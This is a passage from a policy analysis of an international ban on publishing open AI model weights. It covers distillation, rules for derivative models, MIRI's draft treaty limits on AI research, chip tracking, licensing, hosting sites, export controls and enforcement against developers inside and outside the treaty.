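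An outsider would find such an accusation hard to check. A model's weights contain no record of where its training data came from, and a resemblance in style proves little. The best evidence is the teacher model's logs, but these belong to the company making the complaint, and fraudulent accounts obscure who sent the requests. Under a rule like Aguirre's, Kimi K3's legal compute total would depend on those logs and on Fable's training compute, which Anthropic would have to reveal. The MIRI draft's Executive Council, if it heard the case, would initially consist of the governments of the complaining company and the accused company.

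Some of the largest American open-weight releases of 2026 are in turn built on Chinese models, so counting by lineage would add Chinese training runs to American totals.

American laboratories have asked Congress for an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against distillation and theft. The Manhattan Institute would support the exemption if the laboratories regularly published capable open-weight models that had passed independent risk evaluations. It thinks the laboratories withhold even their older models partly because they fear distillation. Weights are more useful for distillation than a hosted service because whoever holds them can generate unlimited answers and see the probability the model gives to every possible next token.

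### Choosing a rule for derivatives

Counting by lineage is the only approach that includes the teacher's compute in the total, but taken literally it would count too much. One AI-written paragraph in the training data could add all the training compute of the model that wrote it, unless a person had substantially changed the text. Much of the web now contains such paragraphs. If Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4 is right, two teachers of that size would use up Aguirre's whole allowance of 10²⁷ FLOP before the student's training began. A workable version would need a minimum share of AI-written data below which the teacher doesn't count, and negotiators would have to choose that share with little evidence.

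A treaty could add up only the compute that people used to fine-tune a model after it became exempt. With a limit of 10²³ FLOP, the chain of twenty groups would become unlawful at the twelfth, and that group would need to know how much compute the previous eleven had used. Many developers already name the parent model when they upload a derivative, and a treaty could require them to state the compute as well. Careless or dishonest uploaders would still leave gaps in the records.

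Testing the finished model avoids the need for records, because a dangerous model fails the test whatever it was made from. Testing also suits merges, which use too little compute to reach any threshold. The difficulty is that there are so many models. If one person could test a model in a day, a hundred people would need about six working years to test Qwen's existing derivatives. Hosting sites could instead run a quick automatic test on every upload and send only the strongest models to specialists. The MIRI draft would need a change to allow this, because Article XIII provides for tests only on models from declared training, and the small runs that cause the problem are undeclared.

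The remaining option puts the burden on whoever published the original weights. California came close to this with SB 1047, which its governor vetoed in 2024. The bill's "covered model derivatives" included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that these did not create unreasonable risks of catastrophic harm. Anyone who used at least that much compute for fine-tuning, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken over the duties.

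This approach is practical because the publisher is a single, known company and regulators can act before release, while the weights are still private. A publication ban based on it would judge a model by what others could readily make from it, and would leave small derivatives of approved models alone. The weakness is that the publisher has to guess what others could make. Alibaba, for example, released a Qwen model months before Muennighoff and colleagues showed what training on 1,000 examples could do to it.

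A ban on releasing a model's weights also wouldn't stop others from using its hosted version to train a student model, which can be done without the weights. The equivalent duty would fall on the company hosting the model, which would have to check who its customers are and watch for bulk copying of answers. Under a treaty that dealt only with weights, closed models could still supply much of the ability in the next generation of open ones.

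## Limits on publishing AI research

Under a ban on releasing weights, developers could still learn from research papers and hosted models. A paper that explains how to train a model with less computation helps every reader who has the chips, and a threshold for weights or training runs doesn't apply to the paper. MIRI's researchers therefore want states to restrict some AI research as well as large training runs, and they include both restrictions in their draft. In the United States, the research restrictions would probably be challenged in court.

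### Why a compute limit leads to a limit on research

If the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, and one invention such as the transformer can cut it 7.2-fold, a fixed compute limit soon allows models that its drafters meant to stop. Scher and colleagues also worry about approaches other than deep learning, which trains the large neural networks behind today's models. Such approaches would probably need far less compute, so inspectors would learn much less from counting chips. The researchers think large savings are still possible because people learn from far less data than current models do.

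The threefold figure may be too low. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) collects estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. A December 2025 post on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* argues for the 60-fold figure for "catch-up" progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an existing ability falls. At that rate, a tenfold margin below the limit would disappear in under seven months, instead of about two years at the threefold rate.

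Chip controls would miss much of the research behind these savings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on fewer than 8 H100 chips. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 without declaring them. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes more chips. If most valuable ideas need such tests, chip controls would already restrict some of this research, and a research ban would add less.

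The drafters also fear training on scattered hardware. A large run normally uses thousands of chips joined by fast cables in one place. Distributed training spreads the work over several sites that exchange updates less often. If it worked well enough, a group could combine many small clusters that it did not have to declare, and could add home computers if the methods suited consumer hardware. Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups both still publish research on distributed training. This research could undermine a treaty without making any model more capable.

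### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII covers research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four fields:

- Better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute it needs.
- Distributed training that would let developers work outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get round the compute limits.
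- Advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

"Significantly" and "dramatically" qualify only the first field, so on its face the article restricts any improvement in AI chip design, which is most of what Nvidia's designers work on. Scher and colleagues include chips because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

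A Research Controls division inside the technical body, with a representative from each member state, would sort restricted research into controlled research, which governments would monitor and let the division review, and prohibited research, which they would ban. The draft doesn't specify which projects belong in which class, and Scher's later paper deliberately leaves the question open. In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately move the boundary for thirty days, which could make a laboratory's existing project unlawful.

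Paragraph 4 extends the ban to helping with prohibited research. Parties must not "assist, encourage, or share" it, and the examples include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing it. Scher and colleagues have in mind a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Read literally, the paragraph binds governments, and their duty to police private people covers only conducting the research. Neither rule might cover a private journal that printed somebody else's prohibited result. The drafters evidently want to cover it, because their notes suggest that governments start with publication and funding. The drafters expect most researchers to obey the law and to want to stay employable.

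Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, remains lawful as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. That condition could be hard to apply. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer tested it mainly on translation, and an official could reasonably have classed the paper as work on an application at the time.

*Article VIII*, the earlier version on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, is broader. It restricts all training methods optimised for consumer hardware, all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and anything that makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It has no exemption for applications.

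### How officials would check on researchers

Under Article IX, each country would give an agency the job of staying in touch with scientists in neighbouring fields, telling them where the limits lie and punishing violations. The agency would also run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, since scientists can't always predict what an experiment will show.

The international checks focus on people. American and Chinese officials could interview anyone who had worked on restricted topics or was working on something close to them, and the person's home state could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. The Research Controls division could also track where such people worked and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories. A friendlier precedent for tracking jobs is the International Science and Technology Center,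 which from 1994 kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues think such limits are manageable because only a few people are critical to the research. Six papers and announcements from leading AI companies credit 2,708 contributors. From this, they estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues concede that an unconventional approach might need only a few people and common hardware.

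Scher lists 28 possible checks, two of which apply directly to papers. Researchers in high-risk fields could register their plans before starting and submit their results before publishing, with software doing much of the screening. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, and he admits that the later effects of research are hard to predict. Computer scientists would also have to change their habits, because some of them work partly in public on shared code sites.

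He informally expects criminal penalties to cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, which is a crude assumption, then at 10 percent of the effort a threefold yearly saving in compute would shrink to about 1.12-fold, and a tenfold margin below the compute limit would last about 21 years. If the saving at full effort were instead 60-fold a year, the margin would last less than six years, short of the decades that MIRI's researchers think a halt might need.

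### What the other proposals leave free

Most of the other proposals restrict models and developers, so their main terms don't apply to papers. Miotti's treaty bans AI "systems" above a compute limit, and a description of a training method isn't a system. A government might argue that research towards superintelligence is part of "developing" it, which Article II(4) forbids, but Miotti proposes responding to better methods by revising the limit. Trager and colleagues propose licensing firms that train large models, and Scholefield and colleagues propose auditing developers above a threshold. Özcan and colleagues want to widen researchers' access. *A Narrow Path* would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems at machine speed, which would rule out one way of doing research but wouldn't limit what people publish.

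Leaving research unrestricted makes sense for a short agreement, because officials can lower the threshold as methods improve. Over decades, the threshold would have to fall to what a home computer can do. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research, so whether to include them depends largely on how long the agreement has to last.

### Results that are hard to classify

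Suppose interpretability researchers, who study how models represent facts internally, find a way to skip a tenth of a model's training. They were working on safety, but Article VIII classes research by its effects and has no general exemption for safety work. At the threefold rate, a 10 percent saving is worth only about five weeks of ordinary progress, so they could probably publish it. They could not publish a saving as large as the transformer's. The version on the book's website would restrict even the 10 percent saving. Leaving the training method out of the paper might not help, since a competent reader could often work it out from the finding.

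The rule on training methods doesn't seem to cover a paper that reports a failed experiment, because the paper doesn't improve any method. But if the experiment was prohibited research, sharing its result is also forbidden. This makes some sense, because a list of ideas that fail at scale would spare a secret project expensive tests. Officials would also want that list, to judge how fast methods were improving. Treating such results as controlled research would let the technical body read them without making them public.

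Developers may train a model below the reporting line of 10²² FLOP and publish its weights without approval, but publishing the training method could still be prohibited. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a model's contest score with 1,000 worked examples, in a run far below the reporting line. A strict official could have called the method a significant gain in ability and prohibited the paper. Developers also can't always publish the weights and withhold the method, because anyone who runs a model has to know its architecture. If a small model had a new and more efficient architecture, a government that enforced Article VIII strictly might have to block the release of its weights.

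An AI system could also discover a prohibited method, perhaps for a user who doesn't realise that a faster training routine is restricted. Officials can't interview the system, though they could presumably hold the user responsible. Barnett expects rules for human researchers to be far less effective once AI can automate their work. Scher says, however, that intrusive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, though it works only on chips that inspectors know about. He therefore also suggests preventing the training of models that can do AI research, for example by capping code at 5 percent of the training data, and stopping the spread of any that exist. If the weights of such a model were public, people could use it for prohibited research on undeclared chips, so the research ban would depend on a ban on releasing weights.

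### Earlier attempts to keep research secret

Scher and colleagues take most of their precedents from American law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default. Under this "born secret" doctrine, even a bomb design that a private citizen works out alone is secret. Violators face fines and prison.

The doctrine came close to a full court test in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had pieced it together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, but a newspaper then printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November. The order had delayed the article by a few months, but it no longer served a purpose once the information appeared elsewhere. The Supreme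 Court never ruled on whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press.

Other American controls are narrower. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies place secrecy orders on patent applications, which can forbid an inventor to publish or even use the invention. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. But agencies can only issue an order on a patent application, and AI researchers often publish their methods without filing one. Export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so it could apply to a university seminar. Current rules largely exempt fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, so the government would have to narrow that exemption to enforce Article VIII.

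Cryptography is the closest parallel, because it also involved software that civilians wrote and wanted to share. Until 1996 the State Department controlled encryption software as a munition. In 1994 it found that Bruce Schneier's printed textbook *Applied Cryptography* fell outside its controls, but that a disk containing source code from the book was a defence article and needed an export licence. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the export rules unlawfully restrained his speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules first. In 2000 another appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but left the government some room to regulate what the code does.

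Scientists have sometimes agreed to limit their own research. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California recommended against certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. These included cloning genes for toxins. Scher and colleagues cite this as evidence that researchers may accept prohibitions when they face a new danger. However, the Asilomar limits applied to experiments and left scientists free to publish. American authorities also relaxed the resulting rules within a few years, as experience eased the early fears, whereas the MIRI draft could restrict research for decades.

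### Free speech and academic freedom

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that stop publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. A system in which officials approve papers before publication would repeatedly face the same objection. Signing a treaty wouldn't remove it, because in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) the Court held that an international agreement can't override constitutional rights. The government's best argument would be that a training method is closer to a bomb design than to a history of a war. One judge accepted that argument in the *Progressive* case, but the article there described one known weapon, whereas a paper on cheaper training has many harmless uses and only a disputed link to catastrophe.

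The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to share information but lets states restrict it by law where necessary for national security. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires states to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. The United States has ratified only the first and China only the second, so the two governments that would run MIRI's agreement have different obligations under international human rights law.

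Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but argue that it is necessary. They answer the objection that their plan would help authoritarian governments by saying that the current course is worse, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear publications, and they suggest narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. This defence depends on the case that superintelligence is near and dangerous, so someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing today's open models has much less reason to accept limits on papers. Scher and colleagues also warn that officials could misuse the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

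Some safety researchers object that the ban would slow the search for ways to make AI safe. They want to experiment on more capable models and use them as assistants, and a rule against improving models would limit both. The draft allows exceptions to its training limits for safety evaluations, but a team would need approval from a body whose main job is to stop AI from improving. Scher and colleagues reply that the first human-level AI systems might be neither aligned with human interests nor controllable. They accept that more capable systems would be more likely to solve the safety problems, but say that building them adds to the risk of catastrophe.

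Barnett raises the further problem that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. People elsewhere could still easily read papers posted from those countries.

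## Detecting violations and enforcing the ban

Officials can easily detect a public release of banned weights because the developer has to tell people where to find the file, but by then other people may already have copies. Inspectors may struggle to find a secret training run, but if they do, they can stop it before anyone outside has the model. Enforcement of a release ban therefore has to work before publication, either by controlling what a developer needs to build and keep a model or by deterring developers from publishing.

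Open weights do give inspectors one advantage. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) points out that researchers anywhere can examine a published model and check it against a standard, so neither country has to trust the other's word. This helps with a capability threshold, because anyone can rerun the tests, but much less with a compute threshold, because the file shows how many parameters a model has but not how many operations were used to train it. Scher and colleagues list joint American and Chinese standards for open weights, covering risks such as biological weapons, among the steps governments could take before any agreement.

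### Finding the chips

The MIRI draft's limit of 16 undeclared H100s is based on how long that many chips would take to train a model. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, and Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of that. At that rate, 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold and two years to reach the main limit on training compute.

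Larger clusters can reach the limits much faster, so the draft's appendix proposes registering them first. The table gives the proposed timetable. Its times for the post-training limit are calculated as a tenth of those for the main limit.

| H100s in one cluster | Time to 10²³ FLOP (post-training limit) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (main limit) | Planned registration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
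| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 days | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 11.7 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the authorities would register each size at about the time it could first finish a run at the main limit, or a little earlier. That would be too late to enforce the post-training limit. Someone with 100 chips could take an exempt model, train it further up to that limit in 12 days, and publish the result almost three months before the planned registration date. The timetable also conflicts with Article V, which gives states 120 days to find every covered cluster and move it into a declared facility.

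Intelligence agencies can easily find the largest data centres. One H100 chip uses about as much power as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need as much as a small city, and satellites can see the transmission lines. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. But a cluster of 100 chips uses only about 70 kilowatts before cooling, so police would need sales records, informants and sting operations against chip dealers to find one.

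New chips are easier to track because only two or three companies make most of the specialised memory they need. Under Article VI, officials would track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. The system would initially miss many existing chips, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Just 1 percent of the lower figure, or 1,000 chips, could finish a banned run in 12 days if gathered in one place.

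Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would check what the chips were doing. Article VII allows tamper-proof cameras, power measurements, and reruns of the owner's declared work to check the declaration. It also allows slower cables between chips, which would let a company keep serving customers but not train large models, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Checks built into the chips themselves could eventually replace many of the visits, but Scher and colleagues think ideal versions are two to five years away.

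None of these checks would detect a release, because uploading a file takes almost no computing power and can be done from a laptop. Chip controls therefore enforce a ban on training but do almost nothing to enforce a ban on publication alone.

### Licences and security at the developer

Enforcement of a ban on releasing weights has to start with the developer that holds them. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can place constraints on frontier development and deployment that outsiders can verify and independently audit. This suits a closed model, whose developer keeps both the weights and the records of their use. For an open model, auditors can check everything up to the release but very little afterwards, so a licence would have to require the developer to notify the regulator before publishing the weights and wait for an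 answer.

In the United States, such a requirement could be hard to defend in court. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, which requires a censor to decide quickly and to go to court to justify any refusal. If judges applied these protections to weights, regulators would have little time to test each model and would bear the burden of proof.

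The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in 2026, would create some of these powers, including an emergency shutdown authority and a licensing scheme for companies with very large revenues and AI spending. In *AI #179 Part 2*, written before he had studied the full text, the blogger thezvi worries that the bill gives enforcement to a single official in the Commerce Department and permanently prevents the states from acting. If that official lost interest, nobody else could enforce the law. He also argues that no law can prevent catastrophic misuse if it lets anyone publish any model regardless of what the government decides. This seems logically right, but it doesn't settle how many models a law should stop.

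A licence binds the company, but a thief or a disaffected employee could still leak the weights anonymously. Leaks are the hardest kind of release to deter because the leaker may never be identified and punished. Any of the approved researchers who had Meta's first LLaMA model could have been the source of the 2023 leak. Closed developers keep fewer copies and can limit how fast data leaves their systems, as Anthropic began doing in May 2025. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabits a second, a file the size of Kimi K3 would take more than 14 days to copy instead of a few hours, which would give security staff time to notice. The limit wouldn't stop someone who could carry the weights out on a drive.

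Developers could also make tiny, harmless changes unique to each authorised copy, so that investigators could trace a leaked one. A careful leaker could try to erase those changes by adding noise to the weights or training them a little further.

The MIRI draft has no rule on leaks, but it protects whistleblowers. Article X cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop them from reporting a violation, and it offers them and their families asylum. It covers only people who report to the coalition or a member government, so it would not protect an employee who posted the weights online to prove that a company had trained an illegal model, which would do more damage than the company had done.

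### Hosting platforms

Most releases go through a hosting site such as Hugging Face, so the site is the last place to stop an ordinary upload. Existing laws on online content mostly require a site to remove material after someone complains. One of the fastest, the European Union's regulation on terrorist content, gives platforms an hour to comply with a removal order. An hour is still too long for weights. A server with a ten-gigabit connection could copy Kimi K3 in about 21 minutes, and a home user with a one-gigabit connection could copy OpenAI's much smaller gpt-oss-120b in about eight.

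A treaty could instead require sites to hold large new files for a few days before making them public. The site or a testing institute could use that time to check the developer's licence and run some tests. This would delay every large release, including harmless ones, but it would burden developers much less than a ban.

Sites would also have to recognise banned models when other people re-uploaded them. They can spot an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But compressing the weights, as many users do, changes the fingerprint completely. Sites would then need to compare how the models behave, which takes more computing and gives less certain results.

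Developers don't have to use a hosting site. In December 2023 Mistral announced its Mixtral model by posting a link for BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file directly to one another. No company runs that network, so regulators can't order one to remove the file. Duties on hosts would stop companies that want an ordinary, convenient release and would make banned models harder to find, but they wouldn't stop somebody determined to release a model.

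Other hosts run models for paying customers. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, which opposes an American ban on Chinese open models, asks how such a ban would apply to an American company running one on its own servers, or to an improved version hosted in Europe. If the European Union joined the treaty, its rules for hosts could match the American ones. A company using its own servers would be harder to police. Officials could find it if it needed a cluster that had to be declared, but otherwise they would probably have to rely on tips.

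### Penalties and export controls

Each government would need its own penalties for companies. *A Narrow Path*, the plan from ControlAI, proposes some of the toughest. Regulators could end projects, permanently revoke licences and prosecute individuals, and in extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. Under the EU's milder AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can ask the provider to withdraw or recall the model.

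Penalties on companies may not deter one that is failing and has nothing left to lose, and a government that secretly wanted the model released might not impose them. Prosecuting executives and engineers personally would help with the first problem, since their employer's bankruptcy wouldn't protect them from criminal charges.

The United States has already used export controls to restrict access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before making its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models available to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order came in an unpublished letter, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and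 Chinese AI Models*. A second letter two weeks later exempted some trusted partners, and access to Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards.

The American government withdrew two hosted models from users around the world with one letter to one company. According to the legal site Lawfare, this was the first American export control on a model rather than on chips. The next day Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, promising access that no border could interrupt. The government could do nothing comparable about GLM-5.2, because users were running their own copies.

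Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. These include the chips, the closed file, companies that host or sell access to a model, and remote access to chips abroad, since a developer that can't buy chips may be able to rent them.

American export law is badly suited to stopping publication because it generally doesn't cover information that is already public. The abandoned export rule of January 2025 kept this principle, so a developer would have needed a licence to send the weights of a very large closed model to a customer in many countries, but not to publish them for anyone to download. The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. Just Security, another legal site, also attributes the exemption partly to the backlash against California's SB 1047.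 It expects controls on open models to be easy to get around and would prefer governments to assess each model's risks and choose a suitable form of release.

A government could close this gap by requiring an export licence for the upload itself. China may be moving in that direction. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses reports that the Chinese commerce ministry has held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about export controls that could limit the transfer of weights abroad. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets Beijing's proposal for new controls as a sign that the government could stop the outflow of open models, though it isn't doing so now. If China signed a treaty, it could use the same licence requirement to enforce the treaty against Moonshot AI before an upload.

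### Inspections, disputes and force in the MIRI draft

Article X of the MIRI draft relies first on each state's own spies and satellites. Members promise not to interfere with one another's monitoring or to conceal their activities from it, a rule that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in their missile treaties. A member with credible information about a suspicious site can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place that the host state hasn't declared. The host must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, other members can watch it and search people and vehicles as they leave. Each member faces at most 20 such inspections a year.

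In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. The draft partly makes up for this with permanent inspectors at declared sites and separate American and Chinese verification programmes, which receive everything the technical body learns. Neither measure gives either country a right to enter an undeclared building.

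Under Article XI, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, demand that the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. The consensus rule applies here too, so the council could punish a smaller member much more easily than the United States or China.

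Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks on AI projects and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. To act, a state needs credible evidence that somebody is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits has this aim. The target may be a country that never joined. Except in emergencies, states should first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that acts must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not seize territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

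These safeguards are weaker than they look, because one state can decide on its own that the evidence is credible and the council reviews the action only afterwards. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could block a finding against itself. The draft also invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before an attack, and a large training run is very different from what most of them mean by an armed attack. A country that hasn't joined the treaty hasn't consented to these terms, and UN members' obligations under the Charter override those under other treaties.

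Scher and colleagues reply that states already act this way. They cite the Stuxnet software that wrecked Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They think that deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences in advance and that written conditions could help prevent misuse. But these examples concern a few facilities that an attacker can damage. Publishing weights isn't among the violations in Article XII, and a strike would serve little purpose once the file was public. The article can help prevent a release only if states act during training, when they know the least about what the model can do.

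### When a company inside the treaty publishes

Suppose a company in a member state secretly trains a model above the MIRI limit and uploads the weights. If hosting sites hold large files for a few days before publishing them, the site's operator asks for a licence, finds that the company has none and calls the regulator. The government can then stop the release completely, and the upload also exposes the illegal training run.

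Without a waiting period, or if the company uses BitTorrent, the government can act only after copies have started to spread. Officials can order sites to remove the file, arrest those responsible and take control of the company's chips. Article IV also requires the government to report the illegal run to the technical body. If another member suspects that officials knew about the run, it can lodge a complaint. In the 36 hours allowed for an acknowledgement, one person with a fast home connection could download a file the size of Kimi K3 ten times, and by the time the full explanation was due, nobody would know how many copies existed.

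If a company trained the model before the agreement, only a ban on transfer and possession, like the one Miotti proposed, would cover the upload of its weights. Prosecutors could then act against people they could identify. That would probably include most businesses but few of the people they worried about most.

Besides restricting hosts and further training, governments could warn software companies about the kinds of flaw the model can find, so that those companies can patch them quickly. Governments could also punish the company that released the weights. That wouldn't recover the weights, but it might deter other companies from releasing theirs.

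### When the developer is outside the treaty

If the developer is in a country that has refused to join, nobody can require that country's government to license, inspect or punish the developer, because under international law a treaty generally creates no duties for a state without its consent. The coalition's main tool is control of the hardware supply, since Article VI sets a presumption against selling AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders. On MIRI's figures, a training run up to the main limit needs 1,000 H100s for 12 days. Those chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which many governments and companies could afford, so the obstacle would be finding a seller. Smuggled chips are already in circulation, so that wouldn't be very hard.

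The developer could also remotely rent chips in a member country. The draft allows this because inspectors would monitor those chips, but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could cut off rentals and access to hosted models if necessary. Cutting off access to hosted models would also make distillation harder. A developer that only wanted to fine-tune a published model might need no more than 16 chips, and the coalition probably wouldn't find out until the developer uploaded the result.

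Financial pressure would affect some developers more than others. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes the strategy behind China's free models as giving away the weights and selling products around them. A company that does this has foreign customers and bank accounts that the ban's members could cut off. In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, according to Trivium China. Sanctions would matter less to a state laboratory, and hardly at all to an anonymous group. They also usually come after a release, so they are useful for discouraging the next one.

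Under Article XV, a state that withdraws must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its covered clusters and chip-making equipment. The article doesn't mention weights, so a departing government could comply and then publish the weights of the best model its companies had trained.

Once the weights are online, member countries can act only within their own borders. Tech Policy Press quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights. It compares this objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and argues that safety reviews mean little unless governments can ban the models that fail them. The comparison helps the case for a ban, because a law can reduce how many people misuse something without stopping them all, but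 weights are much easier to copy than guns.

Peng's objection is strongest against a ban in one country. If the United States and China both enforced the limit, few developers elsewhere could currently produce a model near the frontier, and the coalition could concentrate on those few. Just Security similarly argues that export controls in general may buy time but can't determine who leads in AI when open weights and the people who adapt them are spread around the world.

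### Whether regulators would enforce the rules

All of these instruments depend on officials willing to use them against their own country's companies. *A Narrow Path* assumes that each country will have a regulator independent enough from politics to shut down a national champion. One critic, who tested the plan against how China is governed, considers this unrealistic. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and can come under pressure from ministries, local governments and the companies themselves. A regulator might start by overlooking slight underreporting and end up protecting a laboratory well over the limit.

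Local officials are a particular weakness in enforcement because their careers depend partly on growth and investment. In the early years of China's 2013 clean-air campaign, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. Enforcement improved when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Officials in a city with a successful AI company could have similar reasons to delay an inspector.

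American regulators have weaknesses too, as the criticism of the FRONTIER Act shows. The June letter to Anthropic came from a department that answers to the president, with no published rule or independent agency behind it. A treaty that depended on independent regulators might therefore lack them in both countries.

The same critic wants a treaty to require competence and outside checks instead, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where state regulators work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency can also provide equipment and training, which gives outsiders an acceptable reason to be at local sites. The precedent is limited because China and the United States, as recognised nuclear-weapon states, choose which of their civilian facilities to open to the agency. A ban on secret training runs would require inspectors to enter buildings that neither government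 had offered.

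## The argument for an international limit, premise by premise

The inspections, licences and penalties that a ban would need are expensive and intrusive, so advocates have to show that it would prevent something worse. They don't all fear the same thing. MIRI's researchers mainly fear superintelligence, while biosecurity specialists worry more about terrorists and criminals. Their arguments combine into four premises and a conclusion:

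1. Some models above the threshold could enable mass harm or bring superintelligence closer.
2. Safeguards built into published weights do not hold.
3. Withholding weights delays dangerous users more than it delays defenders.
4. A national limit fails if a developer in another country publishes an equivalent model.

Conclusion: the limit must be international.

The argument does not require certainty that a disaster will happen. Scher and colleagues start from a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, which they say many experts accept. They point out that governments impose strict rules, for instance on nuclear power, to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Since nobody can recall published weights, a government that is unsure has a reason to withhold them until it knows more. However, the 10 percent figure covers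 the risk from AI development as a whole, not the part that open weights add.

### Mass harm and superintelligence

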